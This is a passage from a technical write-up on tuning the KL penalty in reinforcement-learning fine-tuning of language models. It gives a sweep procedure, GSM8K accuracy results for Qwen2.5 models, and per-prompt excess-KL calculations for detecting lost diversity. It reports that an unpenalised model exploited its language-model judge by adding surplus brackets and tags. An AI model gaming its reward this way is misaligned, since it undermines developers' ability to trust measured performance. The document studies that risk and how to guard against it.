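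3. Save checkpoints often and record each one's KL from the original reference, in nats per answer.
4. On held-out prompts, measure quality with a judge that training didn't use, pass@k up to the number of attempts the model will get in use, and the number of distinct methods or answers among the acceptable outputs.
5. Compare runs at equal KL as well as at their best checkpoints.
6. Among the settings whose quality is within noise of the best, choose the one that keeps the most variety.

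The procedure includes a run at beta = 0 because how much the penalty helps depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with beta at 0 and 0.05, using either a rule-based checker or a small language model to judge correctness. The table shows true accuracy on the test problems.

| Reward | Model size | Beta = 0 | Beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
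| Checker | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points when the reward came from the checker, but it prevented almost total failure in the larger model when the reward came from the judge. Without the penalty, the smaller model learned to exploit the judge by adding surplus brackets and tags. The coefficient of 0.05 had not been tuned for these tasks, so a smaller value might have reduced the loss with the checker. Even so, a developer who changes the source of the reward needs to run a new sweep of beta.

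Comparing runs at equal KL helps show whether a penalty affects how the policy changes as well as how much. A run with a larger beta may keep more variety simply because it has moved less. In that case, stopping an unpenalised run early would have the same effect, as Gao and colleagues found for their gold score. If the penalised run has better pass@k or more distinct answers at the same KL, the penalty has also affected how the policy changed.

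For binary rewards, a developer can also check how far the KL exceeds the −ln p that full correctness requires. If the reference succeeds 25% of the time on a prompt and a fully correct policy is 6 nats away, correctness accounts for 1.4 nats, and the other 4.6 come from favouring some correct outputs over others. Restricting the policy to outputs that hold 1% of the filtered reference's probability would produce the same excess. For a policy with success rate s below 1, the KL formula from the theory section gives the KL that this success rate requires. At 90%, it is 0.95 nats, so a policy 6 nats away would have an excess of 5.05.

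A large excess is a reason to inspect samples, but it doesn't prove collapse, because the excess also includes changes in wording and, if the policy still makes mistakes, changes among its wrong answers. Wording alone can add several nats in a long proof, even if the policy keeps every method. A small excess is more conclusive because it limits how much the policy can have dropped. If a fully correct policy drops methods that make up a share m of the filtered reference, the excess is at least −ln(1 − m) nats, so an excess of 0.5 nats means that the dropped methods had a combined share of at most 39%. Rare methods can still disappear unnoticed, since losing one with a 5% share adds only 0.05 nats.

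The calculation has to be done for each prompt and the results averaged. If half the prompts have a success rate of 19% and half have 1%, full correctness requires 3.1 nats of KL on average. Using the average success rate of 10% instead would give 2.3 nats and overstate the excess by 0.8. The estimate of p also needs enough samples. Four correct answers out of 16 give a standard error of about 0.4 nats in −ln p, and 16 out of 64 give about 0.2.
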